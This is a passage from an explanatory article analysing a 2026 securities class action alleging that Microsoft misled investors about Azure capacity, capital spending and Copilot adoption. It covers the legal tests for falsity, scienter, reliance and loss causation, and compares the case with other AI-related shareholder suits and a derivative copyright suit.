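On 30 July 2025 Hood said that Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity through December, and that it would spend more than $30 billion on capital equipment and leases in the next quarter. She also said that capital expenditure would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. Investors who listened therefore knew about the shortage but had some reason to expect spending growth to slow.

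On 29 October she reversed the spending forecast, saying capital expenditure would grow faster in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. On the same call she forecast slower growth for Azure and ranked it behind Microsoft's own applications and researchers.

| What the fund says Microsoft hid | After the July call | After the October call |
|---|---|---|
| Azure was short of capacity | Public | Public |
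| Capital expenditure would rise sharply | Partly public, with slower growth forecast for the year | Public, though not the exact amount |
| Copilot and research came ahead of Azure | Apparently not public | Public |
| How many Copilot seats Microsoft had sold | Not public | Not public |
| Copilot needed extra chips because it was failing, if that is true | Not public | Not public |

Microsoft has a strong defence on Azure and spending against people who bought shares after 29 October, and a partial one against those who bought earlier. Hood's change of forecast does not show that she was wrong to give her original forecast, since she attributed the higher spending to rising demand.

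In the Ninth Circuit, a company using this defence must show that the truth reached investors with enough force and credibility to counteract the misleading impression. A finance chief's answer to an analyst on a results call should meet that test, but judges often wait for evidence before ruling on the defence. In the Facebook case, a lower court had dismissed claims because Cambridge Analytica's misconduct was already public knowledge. The appeals judges rejected this reasoning, saying it "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew", The D&O Diary reports.

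The defence does little to answer the allegations about Copilot. Hood said the extra chips were a response to growing use. If Microsoft really diverted them because the assistant worked badly, she disclosed the diversion but not its cause, and her answer could be a half-truth. The June complaint does not challenge her answer, although the new lawyers could add a challenge to it.

### What the executives knew

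Before a case can proceed, the alleged facts must support a strong inference of scienter. The Supreme Court defined that standard in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), which involved a network equipment maker accused of hiding weak demand. Judges must consider all the allegations together, and the inference is strong only if the fraudulent explanation is at least as convincing as any innocent one.

The Ninth Circuit also requires more than carelessness to establish recklessness. The danger of misleading investors must have been so obvious that the speaker either knew of it or chose to ignore it.

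For Copilot, the fraudulent explanation is that Nadella and Spataro knew the seat total was low and people weren't using the product much, and chose measures that hid this. They almost certainly knew the total. The Ninth Circuit sometimes lets judges infer that senior managers know facts central to the business, and the seat total seems to be one. Nadella himself had also complained about Copilot.

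The innocent explanation is that executives promoting a young product naturally talk about its growth. Seat sales were rising. Nadella could complain about a fault, have it fixed, and still believe that Copilot was gaining momentum. Microsoft also published the disappointing total itself, which executives determined to hide it would be unlikely to do. Nadella's share sales add little to the fund's case, because he made them under a plan adopted before the class period.

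On the public evidence, the innocent explanation is somewhat more convincing. A report to Spataro, written shortly before the September conference and showing that usage had missed its targets, would make fraud the more convincing explanation. Shareholders' lawyers cannot yet demand such a report, but they can interview former employees who saw one. Courts accept unnamed witnesses if the complaint describes their jobs in enough detail to show how they would have known.

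The evidence of intent is much weaker for Azure, because it is hard to infer that Hood was trying to hide priorities she had described to analysts in October.

### Reliance and the cause of the loss

Few people who bought Microsoft shares in 2025 can have heard Spataro speak at a Goldman Sachs conference, but they may still be able to claim that they relied on what he said. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that a share price in an efficient market reflects all public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price relies on them. Microsoft is among the most closely followed companies in the world, so the presumption should apply. The company can still try to show that particular statements had no effect on the price.

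The fund also cites *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), which presumes reliance in cases mainly about facts that the defendant withheld. This fits poorly with *Macquarie*, under which the fund's lawyers have to present the case as one about half-truths, rather than omissions, to show a misleading statement. They probably don't need this second presumption.

Relying on an efficient market has a drawback for the shareholders. If the price quickly reflects public information, it should have reflected Hood's warnings in October. The shareholders would then have trouble explaining why the same information made the price fall in January.

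The cause of the fall in the share price is likely to be one of the hardest things to prove. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that investors do not suffer a loss merely by paying too much for a share. They must show that the price later fell because of the facts the company concealed, rather than the economy, the industry or other news about the company.

The January results contained several pieces of news that could have lowered the price.

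| News on 28 January 2026 | Connection with the alleged deception |
|---|---|
| 15 million paid Copilot seats | Direct, because Microsoft had not given the total before |
| Azure growth of 38% in constant currency | Weak, because Hood had forecast about 37% and explained why |
| Capital expenditure of $37.5 billion | Weak, because she had said spending would rise |
| OpenAI's 45% of the contracted backlog | None of the four alleged secrets concerns it |
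| Weak forecast for Windows and devices | None |

An economist working for the shareholders would try to estimate how much of the $48.13 fall came from each item, after removing the movement of the market as a whole. Suppose the answer for Copilot was half. The most that someone who bought during the class period and still held the shares could recover from that day's fall would be about $24 a share. For the 660 shares that the Michigan fund bought during the period:

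660 × $24 ≈ $15,900

The shares it already owned before 1 May 2025 would not count.

The falls in February and March could add to this figure, but only if the news about Copilot caused them. Current and former Microsoft employees told The Wall Street Journal things that investors had not known, so its 3 February article could count as a disclosure of the truth. But other software companies' shares were also falling that week, which is the kind of competing explanation the Court described in *Dura*.

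Appeals courts disagree about how much detail a complaint must give about the cause of shareholders' losses. Facebook had asked the Supreme Court to settle that question too, but the Court has not done so. The Ninth Circuit applies the stricter rule, which requires as much detail about the cause of the loss as about the fraud itself. The fund devotes one paragraph to the cause of its loss, and the new lawyers will probably want to say more.

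### Whether Azure's later growth matters in law

Judges assess a statement by what was true, and what the speaker knew, on the day it was made. If a 2025 statement was misleading, Azure's 48% growth in July to September 2026 does not change that, and weak growth in 2026 would not have proved that anyone lied in 2025.

The later results could still be useful as evidence because they support Microsoft's claim that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, which makes an innocent explanation of the January slowdown more believable. They are less helpful on Copilot, where the dispute is over what executives knew about an earlier version of the product. They may have little effect on a first motion to dismiss, because the judge will mostly look at the complaint and the documents it relies on.

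The later results are also unlikely to reduce any damages. The 1995 act limits what shareholders can recover by comparing the price they paid with the average share price over the 90 days after the truth emerged. Counting from the January results, that period ended in late April 2026, just before Microsoft reported the first recovery in Azure's growth. The 9% rise in the share price after the July results came three months too late to be included in the average.

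### Where the case stands

Under the 1995 act, any investor who bought Microsoft shares during the class period could apply to lead the case. According to KTMC's *Microsoft Corporation (NASDAQ: MSFT) Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026), a summary by a law firm that represents investors, the lead plaintiff directs the litigation for the class and must have a claim typical of its members. Other class members can share in any recovery without acting at this stage. Judges generally choose the applicant with the largest financial stake, which explains how a small Michigan fund could start a case that a national pension system now leads.

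Applicants filed their motions on 11 August 2026, and on 8 September the court put Labaton Keller Sucharow, the National Pension Service's lawyers, in charge. No amended complaint, motion to dismiss or timetable has come to light since then. KTMC names the judge as Barbara J. Rothstein, although its June page gave another name.

An amended complaint usually comes next. It could drop the weaker allegations, add witnesses from inside Microsoft, or extend the case to statements that the Michigan fund did not challenge. Microsoft would then probably ask the judge to dismiss it. The company has not yet had to answer the allegations in court, and no judge has ruled on whether they are sufficient for the case to proceed.

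### Other suits over AI claims

Investors have been bringing more cases like this one. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted seven AI-related securities class actions filed in the United States in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (Shikowitz, McCall and Massa, 2026).

They also report that judges dismiss these cases less often than other securities suits and that companies settle them more often, but they give no percentages. The three are lawyers at a firm that sues companies on behalf of shareholders. The sample is small, at 38 cases in three years, and many of the recent ones will not have finished. A company may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement does not show that it committed fraud.

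Shikowitz and colleagues distinguish several kinds of "AI washing" allegation, in which companies are accused of exaggerating what their AI can do, promising revenue from it too early, renaming old software as AI, or suddenly reinventing themselves as AI businesses. The Microsoft case belongs mainly to the second kind, which includes allegations that a company promoted AI-driven growth before customers had meaningfully adopted its products. Nobody disputes that Copilot uses AI or that companies were buying it.

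In April 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit of this kind against Innodata, a data company, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. They had alleged that Innodata repeatedly changed its image without changing its business, most recently by presenting itself as an AI company. The decision has limited relevance to Microsoft because Microsoft's investment in AI is plainly real.

A suit against Apple is more comparable. Its investors allege that the company promoted a more personal version of Siri when it had no working model and was not close to having one. The case is in California, also within the Ninth Circuit, and as of May 2026 the court had not ruled on Apple's motion to dismiss. The allegation is simpler than the one against Microsoft, because proving that a feature did not exist is easier than proving that customers were underusing an existing one.

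Shareholders of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, allege that it overstated its ability to meet demand and hid construction delays. Hood, by contrast, repeatedly told investors that Microsoft could not meet demand.

The D&O Diary compares the Microsoft case with a suit filed against the software company Oracle in February 2026. In both cases, shareholders emphasize how quickly spending on AI infrastructure rose. That is a weak basis for a fraud claim against Microsoft, because the company published its capital expenditure every quarter, so investors could see what it was spending even if they thought it was too much. The allegations about Copilot's sales and quality are a stronger basis. The D&O Diary also predicts many more suits over AI investment if companies turn out to have built too much.

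### The separate copyright suit

Eric Anderson filed a derivative suit on 30 June 2026 that overlaps with the class action but has a different legal basis. He accuses Microsoft's directors and officers of breaching their duties to the company and of violating section 14(a), which prohibits misleading statements in the documents that companies send shareholders before a vote. His case covers the period from January 2022 onwards.

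The main allegation is that the defendants let Microsoft train AI on copyrighted works without permission while assuring shareholders that it used data "in a manner consistent with global copyright laws". The shareholder's complaint, from the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, cites earlier suits by authors and publishers. One group of authors alleges that Microsoft trained a model on nearly 200,000 pirated books. In June 2026, almost 400 newspaper publishers sued over articles that Microsoft had allegedly copied, some from behind paywalls.

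A company's board normally decides whether the company should sue, so Anderson, unlike the pension funds, also has to ask the directors first or show that asking would be pointless. He argues that it would be, because the directors oversaw the OpenAI partnership and could be personally liable.

ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* reports three recent suits of this kind against executives at Microsoft and the software company Adobe. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, suggests they may be "feelers" to see how courts respond while the law on AI training remains uncertain. She says more could follow if copyright violations begin to cause more obvious financial harm.

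Insurance policies that protect directors and officers do not usually cover copyright infringement, but The D&O Diary (2026) points out that they may cover a claim that directors failed in their duties by allowing it. Some insurers have responded with AI exclusions, though strong competition for customers currently makes these hard to impose.
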